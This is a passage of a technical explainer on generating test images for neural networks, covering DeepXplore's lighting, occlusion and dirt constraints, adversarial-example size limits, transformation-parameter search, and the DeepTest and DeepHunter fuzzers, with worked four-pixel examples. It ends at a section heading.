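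Smoothing reduces the speckle. *Saliency Strikes Back* reports that a gradient without its high frequencies still predicts the network's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradient, so smoothing may lose less than one would expect. But a smooth change can still be unrealistic. Ordinary changes of light would rarely produce a soft blotch that brightens a car's door and darkens its wheels. Olah and colleagues also note that penalising high frequencies discourages real edges along with the noise, and a realistic transformation may well need a sharp edge, such as the outline of a leaf stuck to the lens housing.

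### Adversarial examples

The search for an adversarial example typically uses the same kind of step, but it increases the network's error instead of a neuron's activation. It also usually limits the size of the change so that a person won't notice it.

An invisible change can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the entries of g are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, with an average absolute value of 0.01. A tester changes each of the 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the activation. All the contributions are then positive, and the first-order gain is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the tester instead brightens every value by 1/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the gain is typically around 0.015.

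The change in this example has the same size at every pixel, whereas the greedy change is larger where the gradient is larger. The difference comes from how one measures the size of a change. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains, the best direction is the gradient itself if size means Euclidean length, and the gradient's signs if size means the largest change to any one pixel. If size means the sum of all the changes, the best move is to put everything into the pixel with the largest entry. For the four-pixel neuron, each of these measures gives a different best change of size 0.1:

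| Measure of size | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | +0.071 | −0.047 | +0.047 | −0.024 |
| Largest single change | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum of changes | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three changes looks like a change in lighting. Which change is steepest depends on how the size of a change is measured, and under these standard measures, a change that shifts all the pixels together has no advantage over one that shifts them in unrelated directions.

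Whether this matters depends on where the images come from. Someone who uploads a file to a website can set every pixel exactly, so the invisible noise pattern is a practical threat to an upload filter, and testers should look for it. A driving network gets its images from a camera, so it is more useful to test how dusk or a dirty lens would affect it.

### Why a limit on size does not help

Keeping the search close to the seed image limits the size of the change but not its form, so the search still produces the same pattern, at the largest size allowed. Halving the limit in the table above halves every entry and leaves the signs unchanged. This makes the speckle fainter, but a camera is no more likely to produce it.

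A size limit also rules out many realistic changes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice but which can be large by these measures. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change, but a viewer sees the same stripes.

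The limit may also allow changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change of Euclidean length 19. On a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.05 is a change of length 19.4. If they used about the same image size and scale, a limit that allows this slight brightening also allows the pineapple.

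Handwritten digits have the same problem. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes and found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s. Some digits from different classes were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, whether he measured distance by Euclidean length, the sum of the changes or the number of changed pixels. He preferred to limit the largest change to any single pixel, which did better in this comparison.

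Tramèr and colleagues tested that measure too. They altered 100 digits, trying to change which digit people saw without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. They counted a success when at least about 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. An automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. People making the changes by hand succeeded for 88% at 0.4. These limits are wide. A tighter one would preserve more labels, but it would also rule out more of the lighting changes that a tester wants to try.

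There is little sign of a good alternative measure. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested how well several measures match human perception. It cautions against all pixel-based measures, structural similarity (a formula designed to reflect how people compare images), and comparisons based on a network's internal activations. Of 32 papers on adversarial attacks it surveyed, 27 used pixel-based measures, and half of those did so because other papers had.

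In a study of coverage testing, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images with two standard attacks, one that limits the largest change to any pixel and one that penalises it. They chose these partly because such attacks can produce natural images. Yet in 44 of their 64 results, higher neuron coverage correlated with less natural images, as scored by software. Keeping the changes small clearly did not prevent the images from becoming less natural, although the correlation does not prove that raising coverage was the cause.

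Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a perfect measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. A tester who had one could classify a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, and so would not need to test the network.

A tester can avoid this difficulty by allowing only changes known to be harmless, such as slightly dimmer light. The tester still has to limit each change, since enough dimming turns the whole image black, but no longer has to reject an image just because the change is fairly large. Pei and colleagues similarly complain that adversarial images are limited to tiny, invisible changes unless someone checks them by hand.

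## Editing the gradient so that each step is an allowed change

DeepXplore keeps its images within a constraint by altering the input gradient before each step. The tester supplies a rule that turns any gradient into a direction the constraint allows, and the search steps in that direction. The seed image satisfies the constraint by definition, so every later image does too if each step preserves it.

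Editing the gradient at each step works only if allowed changes add up to an allowed change. Lighting meets this condition, because brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.05 is the same as brightening it by 0.15. But if the constraint allows only one small rectangle to change, and the rectangle's position differs at each step, twenty steps can change twenty rectangles, which violates the constraint.

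Pei and colleagues first considered Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown weight and solves for the weights along with the image. They found that the search could not easily handle most of their constraints in this form, so they wrote a simple rule for each one instead. They don't say which constraints caused trouble, but multipliers are much better suited to "every pixel changes by the same amount", which is a set of linear equations, than to "only one rectangle changes, wherever it may be", which involves a choice among separate positions. A 10 by 10 rectangle has 361 possible positions even in a 28 by 28 digit image.

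### Making the whole image brighter or darker

DeepXplore's lighting rule lets the search add the same amount to every pixel or subtract it from every pixel. To see what this does to the gradient G, suppose we want the uniform change (a, a, …, a) that is closest to it. The squared distance between the two is

(G₁ − a)² + (G₂ − a)² + … + (G_d − a)²

Its derivative with respect to a is −2 times the sum of (G_i − a) over all entries. This is zero when a equals mean(G), the average of the entries, so the projection of G onto the uniform direction has mean(G) in every entry.

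A step of size s adds s · mean(G) to every pixel. The entries of G add up to d · mean(G), so the first-order gain is

gain ≈ s · d · mean(G)²

A square is never negative, so a small enough step raises the objective unless mean(G) is zero. In that case the rule gives no direction, even if individual entries of G are large.

The gradient of the four-pixel neuron's pre-activation is (3, −2, 2, −1), and its mean is 0.5. With s = 0.0333, one step of the projected search raises each pixel by 0.0167 and the pre-activation by 0.033. The greedy change with the same s raised the pre-activation by 0.6, so the projected search needs eighteen steps to gain as much.

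DeepXplore's actual rule, as Pei and colleagues describe it, uses only the sign of mean(G). Every pixel rises by s if the mean is positive and falls by s if it is negative. The step has the same direction as under projection, but its length doesn't depend on the size of the mean. This helps in large images, where positive and negative entries can cancel and leave a mean so small that the projected step would be imperceptible. But the steps don't get shorter near the best brightness, so the search can jump back and forth across it.

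The timings for road images don't fit this description well, since they were about the same at s = 0.01 and s = 100. If each step moved every pixel by exactly s, the smaller setting would need ten thousand times as many steps to make the same change. Either tiny changes were enough, or the software scaled its steps in some other way.

In DeepXplore, G is the gradient of the joint objective, which also contains the networks' confidences. An unrestricted step can improve both the confidence terms and the neuron term by changing different pixels, but the lighting rule can only brighten or darken the whole image. Suppose the confidence terms have a mean gradient of −0.2 and the neuron's is +0.5. If the neuron term is weighted by λ2 = 0.1, the combined mean is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the search darkens the image and the neuron's pre-activation falls. When the rule uses only the sign of the mean,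 the neuron term affects a step only if it is strong enough to reverse the step's direction.

### The road image that became slightly darker

The lighting rule produced DeepXplore's best-known example, a slightly darkened road photograph for which DAVE-2 steers right, into the guardrail, instead of left. The example is convincing because the darkening is mild and doesn't change the road's shape, so anyone can see without a label that the correct direction is still left. Pei and colleagues trained three versions of DAVE-2 on 101,396 road images, and all three had mean squared steering errors below 0.001. Evidently, a small average error on ordinary images does not rule out a large error on a slightly darker one.

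Pei and colleagues tested the networks on separate images, although they describe the car as crashing. A moving car would take new pictures as it turned, and the network might correct its error on the next one. The image shows that the network can make a dangerous decision, but not how often such a decision would cause a crash.

The totals are harder to interpret. Apart from a gallery of examples, Pei and colleagues used only the lighting rule in their image experiments. From 2,000 seed images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network, and between 1,969 and 1,996 for each ImageNet classifier. Changing the brightness was apparently enough to make the networks disagree about nearly every photograph. But the only limit they state on the total change in brightness is the range of pixel values, so a search could continue until the picture was almost black or white.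 The totals would count such an image the same as the slightly darker road.

In a test on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues measured the sum of the absolute pixel changes between each generated image and its seed, and the averages ranged from 171 to 283. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if their values ran from 0 to 1, the average pixel changed by 22% to 36% of the full range. That is a large change in brightness, although a person could probably still read most of the digits.

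Pei and colleagues used this sum to measure diversity and reported that it was higher when the objective included the neuron term. Under the lighting rule, though, a higher sum mostly means that the images differed more from the seed in brightness, which is a rather narrow kind of diversity.

### A neuron that brightening cannot reach

The four-pixel neuron shows how a constraint can keep some neurons inactive no matter how long the search runs. The table shows the same seed image brightened by increasing amounts, with pixel values capped at 1. The last two columns give the pre-activation with the original constant of −2 and with a constant of −3.

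| Brightness added | Pixel values | Constant −2 | Constant −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1.0 |

With the original constant of −2, brightening can activate the neuron at a threshold of 0, but the change must be about 4.2 times as long as the greedy one. A tester should accept the longer change because it looks like better light instead of the speckle that the greedy change produces.

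With a constant of −3, the pre-activation reaches at most −0.8, and darkening only lowers it from its starting value, so no uniform change to this seed image can activate the neuron. The greedy change can activate it, because a step size just above 1.6 / 18 ≈ 0.089 raises the pre-activation past 0 while every pixel stays within its range.

A different seed image may solve the problem. If the pixels start at 0.7, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the neuron with a constant of −3 has a pre-activation of −0.3, and brightening the image by 0.2 raises it to 0.1. DeepXplore benefits because it uses many seed images.

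The lighting rule does not seem to prevent many convolutional channels in real networks from being activated. Leaving out the fully connected layers, Pei and colleagues reached 100% coverage with 9 seed images for digits, 12 for road scenes and 35 for ImageNet. But their default threshold was 0, which is easy to pass when a whole channel counts as one neuron, and the seed images themselves must account for some of the coverage. Some neurons in the fully connected layers were very hard to activate, which may be partly because the lighting rule allows such a narrow range of changes.

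A tester using this constraint can find out why a neuron stays idle. The images reachable from one seed differ only in the total brightness added. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are at most 511 such images, including the seed, the all-black image and the all-white one, so the tester can run the network on all of them. If none activates the neuron, a better search would not help, and the tester has to change the seed or the constraint.

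This also limits the gradient's usefulness. It saves the tester from trying both directions, but 511 candidates are few enough to search without it.

### Clipping and exposure

Pixel values have a fixed range, so after each step the search has to clip them, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Clipping is a projection. *Example 6*, a worked exercise in a set of course notes on optimization, projects a point onto separate limits for each variable in the same way. But clipping treats each pixel separately, while the lighting rule requires all pixels to change together.

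Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5. Brightening by 0.2 and clipping gives 1 and 0.7. If the search then darkens the image by 0.2, the result is 0.8 and 0.5. The first pixel is now 0.1 darker than it was originally, so the contrast between the two has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3. A search that repeatedly brightens and darkens an image can therefore gradually lose contrast in its bright and dark parts. To avoid this, the tester can store the total brightness change, apply it to the seed image at each step, and clip once.

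Forbidding clipping would be too strict. The four-pixel seed could then be brightened or darkened by at most 0.4, and a photograph containing both a pure black pixel and a pure white one could not change at all. Clipping can also be realistic, since a camera loses detail in a bright sky in much the same way.

Clipping also means that a step may not raise the objective. In the table, the pre-activation stops rising once the third pixel is white. But the weights have not changed, so the mean of the gradient is still 0.5 and the lighting rule keeps brightening the image until it is entirely white. To fix this, we average the gradient only over the pixels that can still move in the proposed direction. After brightening by 0.4, these are the first, second and fourth pixels, whose weights are 3, −2 and −1. The average of these weights is zero, so the search stops at the peak.

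Even without clipping, adding a constant is a crude model of exposure. Halving the exposure time halves the light that reaches every part of the sensor, so bright areas lose more light than dark ones, and black stays black. Sensor readings of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, become 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.25 from both readings lowers the average by the same amount but gives 0.55 and −0.05. Clipping then turns the −0.05 into 0, so the dark area loses all its detail while the bright area stays fairly bright. Changes that multiply the pixel values, such as contrast, need a different kind of search.

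Slightly darkening a daytime photograph of a road is a fair test, because for small changes the result hardly differs from a real road in dimmer light. But a road at night also has headlights, deep shadows and more sensor noise, so a network that passes tests on darkened daytime photographs could still fail after sunset.

### Rectangles and specks of dirt

DeepXplore's rectangle rule simulates something blocking part of the camera's view, either by accident or because of an attacker. The rule keeps the gradient inside a rectangle and sets it to zero outside. This is again a projection, because the result is the closest to the gradient of all changes that leave the pixels outside the rectangle alone. The first-order gain is s times the sum of the squared gradient entries inside the rectangle.

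If the four pixels form a row and the rectangle covers two neighbours, the gain is 13s over the first two pixels, 8s over the middle two and 5s over the last two, compared with 18s for the greedy change. Pei and colleagues leave the choice of position open. A tester who wants the largest first-order gain can calculate it for every position, pick the highest, and keep the rectangle there for the whole search.

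The rectangle rule gives up much less of the gain than uniform brightening does. Over the first two pixels, it takes the pre-activation from −0.6 to 0 with a change only 1.2 times as long as the greedy one. It does better because it limits only where the image changes, not what the change looks like. Inside the rectangle, the first pixel still gets brighter and the second darker, as in the greedy step. In a photograph, this produces a patch of speckle over the original scene.

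A real object would hide the scene behind it and have a colour of its own. If a plain strip of brightness v covers the first two pixels, the pre-activation becomes 3v − 2v + 1.2 − 0.5 − 2 = v − 1.3, which is at most −0.3. A plain strip over the middle two pixels gives −1 whatever its brightness, and one over the last two gives at most −0.3. So no plain strip of this size can activate the neuron, although the gradient-filled rectangle can. Someone could print a speckled pattern and hold it in front of the camera, so the rule makes more sense as a model of an attack than of an accident.

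The dirt rule is meant to add small dark squares in several places. At each step, DeepXplore selects a small patch of the gradient. If the patch has a positive mean, the rule sets it to zero, and the picture doesn't change in that step. Otherwise, the rule keeps the patch as it is. Pei and colleagues say this lets pixel values only decrease.

The rule as stated does not guarantee this, because a patch can contain positive entries even when its mean is zero or negative. The middle two pixels of the example have gradient entries of −2 and 2. The rule keeps them because their mean, 0, is not positive. The step then darkens one pixel and brightens the other by the same amount.

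The tester can make sure that the patch only gets darker in two simple ways. One is to set the positive gradient entries in the patch to zero, which keeps more of the gain but darkens the patch unevenly. The other is to replace every entry in the patch with the same negative number, such as −1, which produces the plain dark squares that Pei and colleagues describe. In the second case, the mean of the original gradient over the patch should be negative, since otherwise darkening the patch evenly has no first-order benefit.

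Dark specks can activate neurons too. In the four-pixel example, a speck that turns the second pixel black raises the pre-activation by 0.8, from −0.6 to 0.2. The neuron with a constant of −3 still cannot activate, because even blacking out both pixels with negative weights leaves its pre-activation at −0.3.

The final image depends on where the specks land and on DeepXplore's random choices of network and neuron. In the instructions for their code, Pei and colleagues advise users who want reproducible results to fix the random seed. The specks only roughly imitate real dirt, which sits too close to the lens to be in focus and usually shows up as a soft smudge.

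### Android apps, where the rule is easier to state

DeepXplore also tests networks that detect malicious Android apps. The data describe each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. Some come from the app's code and others from its manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Pei and colleagues let the search change only manifest features, and only from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), so the code stays the same and the app keeps the permissions it needs.

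After computing the gradient, the search considers only manifest features with positive entries. If three absent features have entries of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.2, it may add the first and the third. Features already present stay unchanged. The gain is less certain than for an image because going from 0 to 1 is not a small step, and the gradient may change along the way.

In one case, a classifier marked a malicious app as benign after changes that included adding a Bluetooth feature, an activity and a service receiver to the app's manifest. In another, the additions included permission to make phone calls. The search found 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 seeds for each of the three networks.

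A short program can check this constraint by comparing the features before and after the change. The correct answer is also clear, since an app with the same malicious code is still malicious. No similar program can decide whether a dark blotch on a photograph looks like dirt.

Other kinds of file are harder to edit because their features can depend on each other. DeepXplore's tests of PDF malware detectors change counts of items in the file, in one example raising the number of object endings from 1 to 20. A well-formed PDF needs an object beginning for each ending, so the two counts have to change together. A rule that edits each feature separately could miss this. Weisman, McDaniel and their co-authors make the same point about network traffic and phishing, where an attack is realistic only if it respects complex relationships between features, and they developed techniques for learning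 those relationships.

### Penalties and logical constraints

Projection works well when the tester can easily compute the nearest allowed change. For uniform lighting, this means averaging the change over all pixels, and for a change confined to a rectangle, it means setting the change to zero outside the rectangle. The standard method takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the resulting point. *Projected gradient descent*, another chapter of the optimization notes, implements the projection as a separate function, so users can swap constraints. For uniform brightening, projecting the gradient before the step gives the same result as projecting the image change after it.

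A penalty term is easier to write when the nearest allowed change is hard to compute. The search may then make any change, but the objective falls as the image moves away from the constraint. To favour uniform light, for example, the tester could subtract

(μ / 2) · (sum of the squared differences between each pixel's change and the average change)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. For the four-pixel neuron, the penalty balances the gradient when the differences from the average change are (2.5, −2.5, 1.5, −1.5) / μ. With μ = 10, the first pixel ends up 0.25 above the average and the second 0.25 below it. With μ = 100, the differences shrink to 0.025. They never disappear at any finite strength, so some of the greedy pattern always remains.

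With μ = 100, this small remainder raises the pre-activation by 17 / 100 = 0.17, more than a quarter of the 0.6 that the neuron needs. An image that is almost uniformly brighter may therefore activate the neuron partly through invisible speckle.

A strong penalty also slows the search because it requires smaller steps. The course notes give the reciprocal of the objective's greatest curvature as a safe limit on the step size, which is 1 / 100 = 0.01 here. At that size, the penalized search takes 43 steps to raise the pre-activation to 0, compared with 18 for the projected search at s = 0.0333. If the penalized search used s = 0.0333, the pixel differences would grow with each step.

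The Congrads paper, which presents a software package for training networks under constraints, also warns that penalty methods can get stuck at points that violate some constraints. The paper promotes an alternative and deals with training rather than test images, but the four-pixel example shows the same weakness.

Logical constraints let the tester describe more complicated conditions, such as "either every pixel changes by the same amount, or only the pixels in this rectangle change". They can also cover the network's answer, as in "the steering angle differs from the original by more than 10 degrees". *Domain Knowledge Guided Testing and Training of Neural Networks* (Nagisetty, 2021) presents CGDTest, a gradient-based tool that accepts such constraints. It is meant to combine the speed of testing with the wide range of conditions that formal verification tools can express. Verification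 tools can prove that no violation exists, but they are much slower and handle fewer kinds of network.

Nagisetty compared CGDTest with nine other tools on 26 networks with between 6,000 and 11 million parameters. CGDTest was the most successful at producing adversarial examples as researchers usually define them, and it could also handle two other definitions that some of the other tools could not. If it finds no input that meets the conditions, one may still exist.

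These tests concerned adversarial examples, so they don't show how well CGDTest would simulate dim light or a dirty lens. The tester would still have to describe those effects in a formula, which is hard to do for a smudge on a lens. A formula for uniform brightening is easy to write, but averaging the gradient already produces that change.

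## Searching over the settings of a transformation

A rotation changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, and no simple edit turns an arbitrary gradient into a rotation. The tester can avoid this problem by searching over the settings of a transformation instead of changing pixels directly. The test image is then T(x₀, θ), where x₀ is the seed image, T is a realistic transformation such as a rotation, and θ is its parameter, here the angle. The search varies only θ, so every candidate is a rotated copy of the seed.

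Each candidate is also made directly from the seed rather than from the previous candidate, so losses from clipping don't build up. An image rotated by 20 degrees, for example, is rotated once instead of in twenty small steps that would each blur it a little.

### The slope for a setting

To climb, the search needs to know how the neuron's output a changes with θ. The chain rule gives

da/dθ = G₁ · ∂T₁/∂θ + G₂ · ∂T₂/∂θ + … + G_d · ∂T_d/∂θ

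Here G is the input gradient at the current transformed image, and ∂T_i/∂θ is the rate at which pixel i changes as θ changes. With several parameters there is one such sum for each, but they all use the same G, so the network has to compute it only once per step. (For an idle ReLU neuron, a again has to be the pre-activation, or every sum is zero.)

These are the slopes for the four-pixel neuron with a constant of −2, starting from the usual seed:

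| Transformation | New value of pixel i | Rate of change of pixel i | Slope | Pre-activation reaches 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add b | x_i + b | 1 | 2 | b = 0.3 |
| Multiply by c | c · x_i | x_i | 1.4 | c ≈ 1.43 |
| Stretch around mid-grey | 0.5 + c · (x_i − 0.5) | x_i − 0.5 | 0.4 | c = 2.5 |

For added brightness, the slope is just the sum of the gradient's entries, and its sign gives DeepXplore's lighting rule.

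Multiplying the pixels by c weights each gradient entry by its pixel's value, so bright pixels count most and black ones not at all. Multiplying by a c below 1 also models a shorter exposure better. In the example, the slope is 1.5 − 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the pre-activation is 1.4c − 2. Gradient ascent from c = 1 with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.14 to c each time, so the neuron activates after four steps.

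Multiplying by c and stretching around mid-grey are both called "contrast", but here they need quite different factors, so a contrast setting in a test report means little without the formula.

The chain rule also handles clipping, because a pixel that has turned white has a rate of zero and adds nothing to the sum. When the search multiplies by c, the third pixel turns white at c ≈ 1.67, which cuts the slope to 0.2. The pre-activation peaks at 0.4 when c = 2 and then falls. This peak is higher than the 0.2 that brightening could reach, but still below a threshold of 0.5.

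Two transformations together can activate a neuron that neither activates alone. With a constant of −3, brightening alone raises the pre-activation to at most −0.8, and multiplying alone raises it to at most −0.6. Multiplying by 6 and then subtracting 2.1 gives pixel values of 0.9, 0.3, 1 and 0.9 and a pre-activation of 0.2. But any combination that works on this seed needs a factor above 5, which would turn many photographs almost pure black and white. Writing the image as T(x₀, θ) guarantees that it is a transformed seed, but whether the transformation is still realistic depends on θ.

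### Rotations and shifts

To rotate an image, software finds the point in the seed image that corresponds to each pixel of the new image. This point usually lies between pixels, so the software blends the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones (bilinear interpolation). The blended value changes gradually with the angle, so it has a gradient almost everywhere. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used this to compute gradients for an angle and two shifts.

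A slope is not much help if the objective has many peaks. Suppose the four pixels form a row and we shift the picture sideways, repeating the end pixel to fill the gap. The pre-activation, with the constant of −2, is:

| Shift in pixels | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | none | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

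The value changes linearly between whole-pixel shifts. Even this tiny image has three local peaks, at two pixels left, no shift and two pixels right. A search that starts 1.5 pixels to the right climbs to the peak at two pixels right, where the value is −0.9, and stops there. The peaks arise because a bright pixel meets positive and negative weights in turn as it moves. A photograph has far more detail and moves across far more weights, so it can produce many more peaks.

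The unmoved seed has a further problem. Shifting left from it lowers the pre-activation by 0.9 per pixel, and shifting right lowers it by 0.7, so there is no single slope at that point. A common way to estimate a slope without gradients is to try a small move ε each way and compute

[J(θ + ε) − J(θ − ε)] / 2ε

where J is the objective. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) includes this estimate among its baselines for rotating three-dimensional scans. Counting leftward shifts as positive, it gives −0.1 for our row, which suggests moving right, although moving right makes things worse. Comparing each side with the starting value separately would avoid the mistake.

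Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, trace this kink to bilinear interpolation and show that it also makes adding the effects of separate transformations inaccurate. If a rotation moves a pixel to the right and a shift moves it equally far to the left, the pixel stays put and the kink has no effect, but adding the two separately measured effects counts it twice. They tested predictions of whether a transformation would change a classifier's answer on 16,384 transformed images. Adding separate effects gave 11.97% wrong predictions, and a formula that treats the movements jointly gave 10.23%. Measuring a small move in the combined direction gave slightly fewer, 10.00%, but took more computation. These predictions concern class scores, but a neuron inside the network responds to the same interpolated pixels.

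### Gradient steps against random tries and grids

Engstrom and colleagues compared ways of finding a rotation and shift that make a classifier fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image. The gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 steps. The grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 settings per image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each search, so a lower figure means a better search. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

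| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 grid settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries worked better than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets and took a fraction of the computation. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many low peaks, and on digits they also show large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a network are scattered among angles that don't.

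On the two photograph datasets, the gradient search did about as well as a single random setting. This is strange because the search started from a random setting and had 200 steps to improve on it. Jagged peaks can explain a small gain, but they hardly explain the lack of one, so a better-tuned gradient search might have done somewhat better. The ranking has held up, though. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found the most failures with a grid of 775 settings.

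In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and computes the aircraft's position from them. They rolled the image and searched for position errors above 1,000 metres. On 100 images, gradient search did no better than random search, and it did worse when contrast could also vary. The standard position solver has no usable gradient, so the gradient search used a differentiable substitute. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the result to the jagged objective, not the substitute, whose typical error was close to the standard solver's. But the substitute's mean relative error on the corners the system detected was 58.6%, so it may have contributed.

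GeoRobust did best in their tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built it for this kind of search in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. It uses no gradients. To search angles from −30 to 30 degrees, it splits the range into three equal parts and tests their centres, −20, 0 and 20. It then subdivides the parts that could still contain a worse result, either because their centre scored badly or because they are large and mostly unexplored. Given enough queries and a continuous objective, it converges on the worst setting. In the runway tests, ten rounds cut the range of angles that could still contain a worse result by more than 80%.

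All of these searches maximised a network's error, whereas a coverage tester wants to raise a neuron's activation. A deep neuron's activation is probably just as jagged under rotation, but these experiments don't measure it. The grid has an extra advantage in coverage testing because one pass through the network yields the activations of all its neurons, so 775 transformed images test 775 settings for every neuron. A gradient search has to run again for each neuron it targets.

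The number of images in a grid multiplies with each added parameter. Combining the 775 settings with ten brightness levels and ten contrast levels makes 77,500 images per seed. At the 120 milliseconds that Pei and colleagues gave for a prediction plus a gradient on VGG-16, processing them would take about two and a half hours, though predictions alone are faster and can run in batches. Gradients become more useful when there are dozens of parameters and the image changes smoothly with them. For one or two parameters, a tester might as well try the whole range.

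### DeepTest's search

Some transformations have no gradient to follow. The size of a blur filter, for instance, jumps from 3 by 3 pixels to 5 by 5. DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues built to test driving networks, uses a search that needs only the network's activations. It keeps a pile of images that starts with the seed images.

1. Take the top image off the pile.
2. Apply two transformations to it, each with a random setting.
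3. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier test has activated, save it as a test, put it on top of the pile, and note the two transformations for early reuse. Otherwise, count a failure.
4. Go back to step 2, or to step 1 after too many failures.

The search greedily keeps whatever adds coverage immediately. On the convolutional part of a driving network called Chauffeur, it turned 100 seed images into 254 tests that covered 88% of the neurons. The seeds alone covered 46%, and 7,000 images with one transformation each covered 75%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of guidance, because the guided search could combine transformations and the count of 254 excludes the images it tried and rejected.

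The search puts saved images back on the pile, so transformations accumulate. An image that the search has extended three times has had six transformations. The limits on each setting do not apply to the total, so two rotations of 30 degrees can add up to 60.

DeepTest detects errors by comparing the steering for a transformed image with the human label for its seed. It reports an error if

(human angle − predicted angle)² > λ · MSE

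where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a tolerance. A rule like this, which links the outputs for related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. It needs only one network, but it does require labelled seeds. The idea is that steering should barely change, yet the tolerance can be generous. Chauffeur's MSE is 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a difference of about 0.55. If the error uses the paper's scaled angles, on which 1 stands for 25 degrees, that is nearly 14 degrees.

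The number of errors depends heavily on λ. For single transformations, DeepTest reported 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, with its other settings unchanged.

Tian and colleagues recognised that a rotation of 30 degrees may change the correct steering, so for single transformations they counted only settings at which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes settings that change the correct answer, but it also removes settings at which the answer stays the same and the network fails badly. For example, if a network steered badly in bright light, the filter would discard its brightness errors. After filtering, they checked the 330 reports at λ = 5 by hand and judged 27 to be false alarms, compared with 46 of 820 for the guided search, which had no filter.

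DeepTest also adds rain and fog with image-editing filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the objection that such filters can't simulate complex weather. Later tools used generative models for this.

### How fuzzers limit their changes

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the program do something new. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks, using neuron coverage as one measure of whether the behavior is new. Small changes to an image rarely expose errors, while large ones expose many meaningless errors because the image no longer makes sense. Repeated changes make this problem worse, so DeepHunter restricts the whole sequence of changes that turns a seed image into a test.

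DeepHunter allows at most one shift, scaling, shear or rotation per image, but any number of changes to contrast, brightness, blur and noise, as long as the result passes a pixel check. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must stay within β · 255 of its original value. After a rotation, DeepHunter compares the image with the rotated seed, because comparing it with the upright seed would count the rotation as a large change.

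With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, for example, up to 15 pixels in a 784-pixel digit image may take any value, or all 784 may change by less than 51 levels. A pixel with a value of 200 reaches the 51-level limit at a contrast factor of about 1.25. DeepTest uses ten contrast factors from 1.2 to 3.0, so only the smallest would pass for an image with such a pixel.

These limits can leave the fuzzer with few errors to find. On the ResNet-20 network, DeepHunter stopped gaining neuron coverage after 24 batches and found no errors. It keeps changing an image further only when the image's batch adds coverage, so from then on every test was a single limited change to an image it already had. Guided by five other coverage measures, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 errors on the same network.

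Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, build on DeepHunter but drop its pixel check. They argue that the check suits adversarial testing and can exclude changes in light, weather and motion blur. That seems right, since limits on the size of a pixel change are generally a poor guide to realism. Without the check, the parameter ranges alone must keep the images realistic.

### Choosing the range

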